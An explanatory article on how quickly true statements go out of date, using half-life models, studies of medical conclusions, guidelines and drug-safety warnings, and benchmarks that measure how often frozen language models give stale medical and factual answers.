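# How Fast Facts Go Out of Date, and What That Means for AI Models Whose Training Has Ended

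## How a true statement goes out of date, and how the rate is measured

A language model learns from a fixed collection of text, and people keep using it long after that collection ends, so some of its answers go out of date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, for example, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2, a model Meta released in 2023, who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, and it named Wolf. Tom Wolf was governor when the model's training data ended in September 2022, but Josh Shapiro won the election that November and took office in January 2023.

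Consumer products make the same kind of mistake. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with 22 public broadcasters, reports that in late May 2025 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each answered "Who is the Pope?" with Francis. He had died in April, and Leo XIV had already succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same response. These assistants can search the web, though, and the old name may have come from a page they found, so Llama-2 is the clearer example.

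### What a frozen model can and cannot answer

Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, its weights, until the network predicts text well. A *frozen model* is a model whose weights no longer change while it is in use. Its *stored knowledge* is what it can answer from those weights alone. An election doesn't change the weights, so the model can give users the new governor's name only if a developer trains it further or someone puts the name into the text it reads along with the question. *Retrieval* automates the second method by using software to find documents when the user asks and give them to the model to answer from.

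The *training cutoff* is the date the developer gives as the end of the training data, and *knowledge age* is the time between that date and when a question is asked. In practice, knowledge age is never zero. Anthropic gave January 2025 as the cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4 and released the model in May, so the knowledge age was already four months for its first users. The true gap can be larger because the *effective cutoff*, the date to which a model's knowledge of a given source or subject actually extends, is often earlier than the stated one. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of where models' knowledge of events ends, puts the last boundary for Google's Gemma 3 three months before the developer's date.

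A model whose training has ended also has no built-in way to track the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models openings such as "In 1960 there" and examined which verb came next. The year at which "was" gives way to "is" or "will" marks the present as the weights represent it. On average, that year fell within ten months of the end of the training data. Telling a model the date only partly updates it. An instruction naming a different year changed the year given in the models' output in 94.6% of trials, but it moved the switch in verb tense in only 1.7%. The date alone also does not supply the events that happened after the training data ended.

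A model's stored facts indicate a date less clearly than its grammar does. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to work out the current year from what the models knew, using one set of questions about particular events and another about current knowledge, but neither set gave a clear answer.

A *stale answer* is one that was once correct and no longer is. Giving one with no sign that it may be out of date is *silent staleness*. The alternative is *abstention*, in which the model declines to answer, or answers with a warning, when it may be wrong. Outright refusal is rare; the assistants in the EBU study declined 17 of 3,113 questions.

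### Four ways for a statement to expire

The Pennsylvania answer went out of date because the world changed. The same happened to the statement that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test of chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, refers to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. A model with a 2025 cutoff cannot give that answer from its training. Statements like these usually go out of date on an exact day and are correct until then.

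Elbadry and colleagues define a fact as a pair of an entity and a relation, such as Pennsylvania and "head of government". Its correct answer is constant over an interval, here from the day one governor takes office to the day the next one does. The fact has drifted for a given model if the correct answer at the model's cutoff differs from the correct answer now, so the same fact can have drifted for one model and not for another. An outdated answer can also become correct again. A model with a 2020 cutoff that names Donald Trump as US president was wrong from January 2021 and right again from January 2025, without any change in its weights.

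New evidence can also overturn a belief when the world itself hasn't changed. In 1988 a trial showed that the drug streptokinase was effective in treating heart attacks, according to SciTechDaily's *Samuel Arbesman Explains The Half-Life of Facts* (2012), a summary of a book by the applied mathematician Samuel Arbesman. The drug had worked all along, but the statement that its benefit was unproven was now out of date.

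Guidance goes out of date on the day the panel that issued it replaces it, which may be years after the evidence changed. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American doctors, recommended routine breast-cancer screening from age 50. In 2024 it lowered the age to 40. New evidence often prompts such a revision, but a panel can also weigh the same benefits and harms differently.

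A statement about what the law allows can go out of date when the law changes. British shops could legally sell disposable vapes until the middle of 2025, when a new law made the sale illegal. Anyone who knows which law is in force, and where, can check its text to see whether such a statement is still true.

An answer that was never true belongs to none of these. In the EBU study, Gemini claimed that buying the vapes would become illegal, but the law covered sale and supply, and no earlier law had banned buying them. Perplexity, another assistant, said surrogacy was prohibited in Czechia, where the law neither forbids nor permits it. Full Fact found chatbots presenting rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all of it, which is an error about place rather than time. When Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2 who coaches the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva, it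 gave a name that was not on their list of the club's coaches. They call this confabulation and distinguish it from stale recall.

Measuring how fast facts go out of date requires counting outdated answers separately from invented ones. A model is as likely to invent a coach on the day of its release as two years later, but its outdated answers accumulate. The EBU figure that a fifth of answers had major accuracy problems counts both kinds of error together, so it can't be used to calculate the rate.

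Strictly, a belief that evidence later overturns was never true. The useful test is whether a competent reader with the sources of the day would have accepted a statement. "Valid" is a better word than "true" for a statement that passes this test, and it also covers guidance and rules, which are not true or false in the way a statement naming the governor is.

### From a count of survivors to a half-life

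Suppose someone collects 1,000 statements that are all true today and checks them again every year. The *survival curve* shows the share that are still true over time, starting at 100% and falling. The *expiry rate*, which statisticians call a hazard rate, is the chance per year that a statement that is still true stops being true. The *half-life* is the time it takes for half of the statements to stop being true.

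The simplest assumption is that the expiry rate, *h*, stays the same from year to year. Each year's loss is then a fixed proportion of whatever has survived, so the number of losses shrinks as the set shrinks. In symbols, if *S(t)* is the valid share after *t* years, it falls at the speed *h* × *S(t)*, and the curve with that property is

*S(t)* = exp(−*ht*).

Setting *S(t)* to one half and solving for *t* gives the half-life:

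half-life = ln 2 / *h* ≈ 0.693 / *h*.

SciTechDaily gives 45 years as the half-life of clinical knowledge about cirrhosis and hepatitis. That makes *h* equal to 0.693 / 45, or 0.0154, so about 1.5% of the statements expire in one year and 3% in two. A half-life of 5.5 years, which comes from research on reviews of medical evidence, makes *h* equal to 0.126, so about 12% expire in one year and 22% in two. The two-year figures are the shares of such statements that would be out of date in a model people still use two years after its cutoff.

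(The yearly loss in the faster case is 11.8%, slightly below the 12.6% that *h* suggests, because the set is already shrinking during the year. For slow rates the two numbers are practically the same.)

A constant rate is an approximation, and it can be a bad one for a single fact. Tom Wolf was in his second term as governor of Pennsylvania, which does not allow a third in a row. The chance that the statement "Wolf is governor" would go out of date was close to zero on most days and almost certain on one day in January 2023. Across thousands of offices with different calendars, these jumps average out, and a smooth curve becomes reasonable.

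### Why a single half-life for knowledge misleads

Averaging over facts that expire at very different speeds causes a more serious problem. If half the statements in a set have a half-life of 45 years and the other half have a half-life of 5.5 years, the second group expires faster, so the statements that remain true increasingly come from the first. The expiry rate of the set therefore falls over time, although no individual statement has become more durable.

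| Years since start | Valid, half-life 45 years | Valid, half-life 5.5 years | Valid, equal mixture | Expiry rate of the mixture, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 98.5% | 88.2% | 93.3% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 77.7% | 87.3% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 92.6% | 53.3% | 72.9% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 85.7% | 28.4% | 57.0% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 73.5% | 8.0% | 40.8% | 2.6% |

If a share *w* of the statements expires at rate *h*, and other shares at other rates, the survival curve is the sum of the terms *w* × exp(−*ht*). The overall rate at any moment is the average of the rates of the statements that are still true. This average falls at a speed equal to the variance of those rates, so it stays constant only if every statement expires at the same rate.

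The mixture in the table loses half its statements in a little over 13 years. With that half-life, the simple formula predicts a loss of about 10% after two years, but the actual loss is nearly 13%. At thirty years the formula overstates the loss, predicting that 21% of the statements are still valid when 33% are. A long-run half-life thus understates losses in the early years, when people use a frozen model.

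The gap widens when the fast group is small and very fast. Suppose a tenth of the statements have a half-life of one year and the rest have a half-life of 45 years. After two years, about 10% of all the statements have expired, and almost three-quarters of those are from the fast group. A user would learn very little about either group from an average over the whole set.

News questions show the same spread, though less clearly. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing, had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. These percentages cover every kind of fault in the content, so they are at most a hint of how often answers were out of date.

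### What a measurement has to fix

Researchers have measured half-lives for single facts, conclusions and whole documents, and these are not comparable. Suppose a document contains 20 statements, each with a half-life of 45 years and each expiring independently. The document is out of date as soon as any one of them expires, so its expiry rate is 20 times that of a single statement and its half-life is 2.25 years. After 2.25 years, half of such documents are out of date, but only 3.4% of all their statements are. A half-life for documents is therefore of little use for estimating how many of a model's answers are out of date until it is converted to a half-life for single statements.

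The measured rate also depends on which facts are sampled. Elbadry and colleagues built their questions from heads of government, football and other coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies, partly because the holders change often. This selection makes sense for studying stale answers, but it would be a poor sample for estimating how fast facts in general expire.

The measured rate also depends on when the count begins. A study that follows conclusions from the day of publication includes all those likely to go out of date quickly. A model's training text contains statements of every age, and an old statement that is still valid at the cutoff has already outlasted many others. This would make no difference if all statements went out of date at the same constant rate, but when some do so faster than others, a rate measured from new publications will overstate the yearly loss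 among older ones.

Someone must also judge when a statement has expired. Elbadry and colleagues use dated entries in Wikidata, a public database, which works well for officeholders. When a statement rests on evidence, the date can vary by years depending on who judges. According to SciTechDaily, researchers who went back over the streptokinase trials concluded that the results would already have reached statistical significance in 1973. The old belief could therefore be said to have expired in 1973, based on what the accumulated data could support, or in 1988, based on what the profession had noticed.

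A statement that needs updating is not necessarily wrong. Copilot used a 2022 video about NATO's first meeting after the Russian invasion of Ukraine to answer a question about what NATO does. The Italian broadcaster Rai commented that the answer would have been fine the day after the meeting but lacked context three years later. Such an answer may be incomplete without containing a false sentence. The 45-year figure for liver disease does not separate the two, since it covers knowledge that was "wrong or obsolete". The distinction can make a large difference to an estimate. If one in four expiries reverses a statement and the other three only add to it or refine it, a yearly expiry rate of 12% means that about 3% of answers become wrong each year.

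## How long medical conclusions and guidelines stay valid

*Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues, 2002) gives a 45-year half-life for conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis. The estimate is based on 474 conclusions from articles published between 1945 and 1999. In 2000, 285 (60%) were still true, 91 (19%) were obsolete and 98 (21%) were false. The 45-year figure includes both obsolete and false conclusions, and only about half of those 189 were false. If that share were the same at every age, the half-life counting only false conclusions would be about 87 years.

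### Conclusions of single studies

Nearly three-quarters of the articles came from two journals, *The Lancet* and *Gastroenterology*. The researchers took from each abstract the one conclusion that seemed to sum it up best. Six hospital liver specialists read the conclusions in random order, without knowing the date, journal, authors or study design, and marked each as true, obsolete or false. Three votes were enough to decide the verdict, and if the specialists were tied over whether a conclusion was true, it counted as true.

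This procedure shows whether a conclusion had expired by 2000, but not when it expired. The 2002 analysis treated every expired conclusion as having lasted until 2000, so a claim from 1950 that later work disproved in 1955 would be recorded as lasting 50 years. Clough (2002), in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, pointed out that half the conclusions survived to 45 years but only 26% survived to 50 years. The dating rule probably caused this steep drop.

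In a follow-up, *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010) estimated the year in which each conclusion had failed. The half-life was still 45 years, with 85% of conclusions valid at 20 years and 52% at 40. The steep fall no longer appeared, with an estimated 47% of the 450 non-surgical conclusions still valid at 50 years. An earlier study of the surgical literature also found a half-life of 45 years.

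The new dates also seem to resolve a puzzle about meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials into one estimate. In 2002 their conclusions had a 20-year survival of 57%, against 85% for randomised trials and 87% for non-randomised studies. The researchers had expected better methods to give longer-lasting conclusions. In the follow-up, 25-year survival was 87% for meta-analyses, 92% for randomised trials and 87% for non-randomised studies, and these differences could be due to chance.

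The sample has no meta-analyses from before 1980, so in 2000 very few were close to 20 years old. The fewer items are still under observation, the more each expiry lowers a survival curve. If five meta-analyses are left at 19 years, one expiry lowers the curve by a fifth. The same expiry dated to year four, with most of the 84 meta-analyses still under observation, lowers it by little more than 1%. Poynard and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the factors linked to survival had not changed, which is hard to reconcile with their figures for meta-analyses.

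A second result in the follow-up suggests a half-life longer than 45 years. When the specialists reviewed their verdicts in 2009, they changed only five, judging two conclusions true again and three true ones expired. At a constant rate with a 45-year half-life, about 37 of the 285 conclusions that were true in 2000 should have expired by then. The specialists may have changed so few because they were amending old verdicts instead of judging afresh, and a change needed the agreement of three of the five observers. The conclusions still standing in 2000 may also have been more durable, since they had already outlasted many others. Either way, a 45-year half-life may be too short for the older statements in a model's training text.

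Negative conclusions, such as a finding that a drug does nothing, lasted longer than positive ones. Survival at 50 years was 72% for negative conclusions and 40% for positive ones. Only 2% of negative conclusions were obsolete, compared with 25% of positive ones. This makes sense because a better drug can make an effective one obsolete, but it doesn't change the finding that another drug doesn't work.

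### Systematic reviews

A systematic review summarises the combined evidence from the trials on a question. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005, each about a particular drug, device or procedure. They looked for signals, meaning newer evidence important enough to justify an update. A signal was numerical if a main result, or a result on deaths, had gained or lost statistical significance, or if the size of the effect had changed by at least half. Other signals included a newly discovered harm or a caveat that would affect treatment decisions. They made these judgements without specialists in the reviews' subjects.

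The median review went 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6) without a signal that it was out of date. A signal had appeared within two years for 23% of the reviews, within one year for 15%, and by the day of publication for 7%. Reviews of cardiovascular topics went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

Publication delay accounts for much of the early loss. Only 4% of reviews had a signal within one year of the end of the literature search, and 11% within two. A new review includes the trials found in its search, so it usually takes time for other trials to finish and contradict it. Some of that time passes before the review is published.

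The half-lives of 45 years and 5.5 years can both be right because Poynard and colleagues followed one sentence from each article, while Shojania and colleagues followed all the main results of a review together with its account of harms. If a document has eight independent statements, each with a half-life of 45 years, and goes out of date when any one of them does, its half-life is about 5.6 years. Neither team counted statements, but eight is a plausible number for a review.

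A smaller change was also enough for a review to count as out of date. If newer trials halved the estimated benefit of a drug, that would signal a need to update the review, but a liver specialist would still say that the drug works. The reviewers also searched for new evidence, while the specialists relied on what they knew. The slower figure is the better starting point for estimating how often a model will be wrong about whether a treatment works. The error rate for the size of the benefit or a full list of risks is likely to be nearer the faster figure.

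### Whole guidelines

Clinical guidelines make recommendations based on such evidence. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2001) covers 17 guidelines from that US federal agency. The researchers surveyed members of the original panels, 71% of whom replied, and searched the literature up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could reach no conclusion about one. They estimated that 90% of the guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years and that half were outdated after 5.8 years.

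A constant expiry rate would not leave 90% of guidelines valid after 3.6 years and only half valid after 5.8 years. With a constant rate and a half-life of 5.8 years, the valid share would fall to 90% after 11 months and 65% after 3.6 years. The confidence interval for the 90% point runs from 2.6 to 4.6 years, well above 11 months, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with a sample this small.

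Guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service in England and Wales, show the same pattern. According to *Median Life Span of a Cohort* (2014), about 86% of them were still up to date after three years, and their median life was 60 months (51 to 69). If they had gone out of date at a constant rate with that same median, only 66% would have been up to date at three years.

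The table lists these figures alongside those for reviews and single conclusions. The last two columns give the average expiry rate before and after the early date.

| Study | Valid at an early date | Constant rate through the median predicts | Expiry rate before that date, per year | Expiry rate from then to the median, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHRQ guidelines | 90% at 3.6 years | 65% | 2.9% | 27% |
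| NICE guidelines | 86% at 3 years | 66% | 5.0% | 27% |
| Shojania and colleagues, reviews | 77% at 2 years | 78% | 13% | 12% |
| Poynard and colleagues, conclusions (2010) | 85% at 20 years | 73% | 0.8% | 2.1% |

A constant rate fits the reviews well, but partly because 7% were already out of date at publication, which raises the early figure. The rate for conclusions about liver disease rises with age, but the data beyond 40 years come only from articles published before 1970. The higher rate at later ages may therefore reflect weaker research in those decades more than the effect of age. The rate for guidelines rises about ninefold in one case and fivefold in the other, within a few years.

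### Single recommendations

The pattern is different for individual recommendations. One group of researchers followed 113 of them from four Spanish National Health System guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. The researchers searched the literature again from the year of the original searches and retrieved 39,136 references. They counted a recommendation as expired from the date of the first new study that could justify an update. Clinicians and a methodologist classified the studies. Their initial agreement on which studies mattered was poor, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

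The share of recommendations still valid was 92.0% after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. The annual losses, as a percentage of the recommendations still valid at the start of each year, were 8.0%, 6.8%, 5.1% and 4.3%. A mixture of statements that go out of date quickly and slowly produces a falling rate like this, and recommendations that had attracted many new studies were indeed more likely to need an update.

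The fall in yearly losses, from about nine recommendations to seven, five and then four, is weak evidence that the rate declines. A constant rate would have given six or seven each year, and chance could easily account for the difference. The Spanish figures are good evidence, however, that single recommendations do not go out of date slowly at first, as whole guidelines do.

Guidelines go out of date slowly at first, although their recommendations don't, and grouping recommendations into a document is not enough to explain the difference. The four Spanish guidelines had 249 recommendations in total, about 62 each. If a guideline expired as soon as one of its recommendations did, and recommendations expired independently at the Spanish rate, fewer than one guideline in a hundred would last a year.

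Reviewers evidently tolerate some outdated advice in a guideline, and this tolerance makes the rate at which guidelines go out of date rise with age, even if each recommendation's risk of expiring stays constant. Suppose a guideline has 60 recommendations that each expire at a constant 6.3% a year, roughly the Spanish average, and reviewers call it outdated once 19 have expired. The chance that it is still valid is then about 97% at 3.6 years and about 50% at 5.8 years, an even steeper decline than in the AHRQ curve. Real guidelines differ in length and subject, and reviewers care more about some recommendations than others, which would flatten the curve.

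Review schedules can have a similar effect. At the time of the NICE study, the institute assessed its guidelines three years after publication, so few could officially go out of date before then. In the Spanish study, by contrast, the publication of a single paper set the expiry date. The threshold and the method together could therefore explain the whole difference in shape. The slow start of the guideline curves doesn't show that a particular piece of advice is safe for three years.

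The date on a guideline can also make the advice look more current than it is. The Spanish researchers measured a recommendation's age from the literature search, which happens well before publication. In Germany the median gap between the two was 25 months, according to *Up-to-dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines*. If German recommendations aged like the Spanish ones and their panels made no corrections after the search, about one in seven would need updating on the day they were published.

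A recommendation can need an update without being wrong. Of the 25 Spanish recommendations that expired, new studies changed the direction of one, about drug treatment for depression. That is 1 in 113 recommendations after about four years. Most of the key studies changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation.

Comparing successive editions of a guideline shows more directly what panels change. In *Updated recommendations* (2014), Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues compared nine NICE guidelines with their updated versions, published a median of 7.2 years later. The original guidelines had 1,106 recommendations. After reviewing the evidence, the panels replaced 78 (7.1%) and left 27 unchanged. They deleted 124 (11.2%) and made small amendments to 94. They did not formally review the evidence for the other 783 (71%).

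The 2004 fertility guideline, for example, said that either of two hormones, chorionic gonadotrophin or progesterone, improved pregnancy rates after a certain form of IVF. The 2013 version replaced this with a recommendation for progesterone only. But of the 33 replacements that the panels explained, 11 were changes in writing style, with no medical cause.

Averaged over 7.2 years, the replacements come to about 1% of recommendations a year, or about 2.5% with the deletions included. The true rate could be higher, because the sample excludes guidelines that NICE rewrote completely and because recommendations that nobody reviewed may also have been out of date.

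The proportions are similar in American cardiology guidelines. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) traced 619 recommendations from one edition of 11 guidelines to the next. All were of the strongest kind, which tells doctors that they should use a treatment or procedure. The new editions kept 80.0%, weakened or reversed 9.2% and omitted 10.8%. The share kept ranged from 15% in one guideline to 94% in another. Recommendations based on several randomised studies were kept more often (90.5%) than those based on opinion (73.7%).

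*Lifespan of COVID-19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations between March 2020 and August 2022. NICE could change these recommendations at any time. Its staff searched for new evidence every week, and updates appeared an average of 29 days after a trigger. The median recommendation lasted 739 days. The median was 335 days for recommendations about drugs and 775 days for those about other kinds of treatment.

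Those numbers overstate how fast medical knowledge changed during the pandemic. NICE counted a new hyperlink or clearer wording as an update, and it counted every recommendation in a withdrawn guideline as expired. On the survival curve, a quarter of the recommendations expired between day 739 and day 781. New evidence about hundreds of separate recommendations is unlikely to have arrived in the same six weeks, so withdrawals are the more likely cause. More than half of the recommendations were about how to organise services, and such recommendations could lose their purpose when the emergency eased.

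### Safety warnings after a drug's approval

Changes in what is known about a drug's safety are easier to date, because a regulator's actions are dated and no panel has to judge them. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, public safety communications and new boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label. After ten years, 30.8% of the drugs had had at least one such event, an average rate of 3.7% a year among drugs still without one.

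Among the 71 drugs that had an event, half had their first within 4.2 years of approval. This is not a half-life, because most drugs had no events. Psychiatric drugs had events at 3.8 times the rate of other drugs. Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant before trials have confirmed a benefit to patients, had events at 2.2 times the rate of drugs without it.

Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, looked at 52 cancer drugs in that faster group, approved from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, 36 of them (69%) had been the subject of a safety action. Three-quarters of those 36, or just over half of all 52 drugs, had their first action within 3.8 years, so the half-life here is slightly under four years. The study used a lower threshold than Downing and colleagues because it also counted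 ordinary new warnings on the label, which 33 drugs received. Only six received a new boxed warning.

The rate of change depends heavily on how serious a change must be to count. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* cites a study of 382 drugs that found an average of 0.68 safety-related label changes per year for drugs given standard approval and 0.94 for those given faster approval, or about one change every 18 and 13 months, respectively. Drugs leave the market much less often. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that of the 528 new drugs Canada approved from 1990 to 2009, only 22 (4.2%) later left the market.

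Boxed warnings lie in between. For laboratory-made antibodies, *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* reports a rate of 3.4% a year. Most of these boxed warnings covered a risk that the label already mentioned in an ordinary warning, so someone relying on the old label would have known of the danger but underestimated it. Boxed warnings about a risk new to the label appeared at a rate of only 0.9% a year.

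A drug's label can change even after many years on the market. Among 748 drugs approved up to 2009, half of the boxed warnings appeared after the drug had been on sale for 12 years, The Hospitalist reports, so a ten-year follow-up misses many of them. Among 548 drugs from 1975 to 1999, by contrast, half of the withdrawals came within two years of launch, according to NEJM Clinician (2002).

### Reversals of established practice

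A medical reversal happens when a trial finds that a treatment doctors already use is no better than doing less or than the older treatment. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed one leading journal from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40.2%) reversed the practice and 138 (38.0%) confirmed it.

A later, broader review by some of the same researchers, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials. They report this as 13% of all trials, but 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which cannot be reversed. Among the other 1,644, the share is 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found a lower share in cancer journals, with 64 reversals in 495 trials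 of established practice, or 13%.

Compression stockings are a typical case. National guidelines recommended thigh-length stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10.0% of those who wore them and 10.5% of those who did not. Adverse effects occurred in 5% of the wearers and 1% of the others.

The 24% and 40% figures can't be treated as expiry rates, because researchers tend to run trials of practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. The figures also aren't measured over time. Calculating a yearly rate would require the number of practices in use, including untested ones, and no one has counted them. Some of the reversals are also uncertain. Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for a systematic review of each reversal and found one that confirmed it in only 53% of cases.

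One of the reversals they list is mammography for women in their forties, based on a 2006 trial with 160,921 participants. Breast-cancer deaths were 17% lower in the screened group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial left the question open. In 2024 the US task force decided that screening should start at 40, which made the practice standard American advice again.

Guideline revisions rarely reverse a recommendation outright. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared 292 guidelines on 129 topics from 1990 to 2019, a total of 163 revisions. It found 11 reversals, or about one for every 15 revisions, and a single guideline may contain dozens of recommendations. It counted a change as a reversal only if the new version advised against the old practice without offering a replacement.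 Two of the 11 involved the drug pentoxifylline. The American College of Gastroenterology suggested considering it for severe alcoholic hepatitis in 2010 and withdrew its support in 2018, after further trials found no improvement in short-term survival. The European liver association dropped it the same year.

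## What language models answer after medical guidance has changed

When a panel revises its advice, the old version usually stays online, and a model's training text may contain both. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* describes a case where the training text contained only the old version. When asked about guidelines on scoring a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease, GPT-4, which has a cutoff of April 2023, consistently gave the eligible ages as 40 to 84. An update had since changed that range, and GPT-4o, which has a cutoff six months later, gave the new one.

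A later cutoff fixed that error. Larger tests show that models also give outdated answers about changes that happened years before their cutoff.

### Cochrane reviews whose verdict changed

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 16,501 systematic reviews, dated from 2000 to January 2024, from Cochrane, an international organisation that updates many of its reviews. They used GPT-4o-mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The full set is called MedRevQA. For 1,535 of the questions, the review had more than one edition, and for 512 of those (33%) the verdict had changed. These 512 questions make up MedChangeQA, and two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all of its verdicts by hand.

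A 2011 review called for larger trials to test whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 review concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small.

Eight models answered these questions without being given any documents, and they chose the outdated verdict between 32.0% and 40.6% of the time. Random guessing among the three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time on average. With 512 questions, a random guesser could score anywhere from 29% to 37% by luck, and five of the eight models are in that range.

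A model that guesses could give outdated answers even more often if it favors one verdict. The most common old verdict was "not enough information" (237 of 512), so a model that always gave that answer would be outdated 46% of the time, even with no medical knowledge. For a model that always answered "supported", the figure would be 30%.

Average recall corrects for such preferences. It groups the questions by which of the three verdicts is correct, finds the share the model got right in each group, and averages the three shares. A model that ignores the question scores one third, whichever verdict it gives most often, because its three shares add up to 100%. Vladika and colleagues report average recall against both the old and the new verdicts.

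| Model | Gave the outdated verdict | Average recall, old verdicts | Average recall, new verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 38.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 39.8% | 34.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 37.1% | 30.8% |
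| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 36.6% | 39.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |

All eight models scored higher than the guesser on the old verdicts, by 2.0 to 6.5 points, and six match the old verdicts better than the new ones. The margin of error for a single model is about four points. The models also share much of their training text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. The models probably do favour the old verdicts, but only slightly, and on many of these questions they did little better than guessing.

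Some individual answers are clearer evidence. When asked whether probiotics protect very premature babies from a serious bowel disease, Mistral answered yes and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. The 2023 edition had withdrawn that conclusion and called for more large trials. Another example in the paper is less convincing. Reviewers found very little evidence on routine malaria drugs for people with sickle cell disease in 2006, then found the drugs beneficial in 2019. Llama 3.3 answered that the drugs were not recommended. The paper calls this answer outdated, but the answer matches neither edition of the review.

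Mistral's citation at least gave the reader a date to check. GPT-4o used the word "studies" in 13,493 of its 16,501 answers on the full set but named Cochrane in only two. When the studies behind an answer are old, that word gives the reader no sign that the answer is out of date.

### Successive editions of a guideline

A test with more options can separate stale answers from other errors. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated changes to guidelines and found that seven models had difficulty rejecting outdated recommendations. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used real changes. They paired guidelines with earlier ones by the same organisation on the same topic, then used language models to extract the recommendations that differed and write a multiple-choice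 question about each. Each of the 721 questions in the resulting benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, offers the newer recommendation, the older one, two plausible wrong answers that match neither, and "I don't know".

One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. Under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline, she would not be diagnosed with obesity, because her body mass index is below 25. The society's 2024 guideline also uses waist size and related illness, and by those criteria she has clinical obesity. The question names the society and the year, so the model doesn't have to work out which edition is current.

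| Model | Newer advice | Older advice | Both distractors together | "I don't know" | Older advice as a share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 82% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 71% |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 63% |
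| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.3% | 15.9% | 6.2% | 31.6% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% | 60% |

(The rows for the GPT models add up to less than 100% because about 9% of their answers were invalid.)

When GPT-5 answered wrongly, it chose the older advice five times as often as the two distractors combined. Had it chosen its wrong answers at random, it would have picked the distractors twice as often as the older advice. This skew toward older advice is much stronger evidence of staleness than the Cochrane figures, because guessing cannot produce it. For each of the 14 models in the study, the older advice makes up more than half of the wrong choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

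The distractors make the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. A panel of experts once recommended the older advice, while a language model made up the distractors. In a question about radiotherapy safety checklists, one distractor would remove human verification and skip formal risk analysis. A reader who had seen neither edition could rule that out.

The 15% also applies only to advice that changed. In the nine NICE guidelines that Martínez García and colleagues compared, panels replaced 7.1% of recommendations between editions. If a model was asked about all the guidelines' recommendations and gave the old version for 15% of the replaced ones, about 1% of its answers would be out of date for that reason.

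### No sharp drop at the cutoff

Guan and colleagues found that the more recently an updated guideline was published, the less often models chose its advice. The decline was roughly linear. If the training cutoff were the only problem, accuracy would have stayed level for guidelines published before the cutoff and then dropped. They suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in training text than older, widely cited ones.

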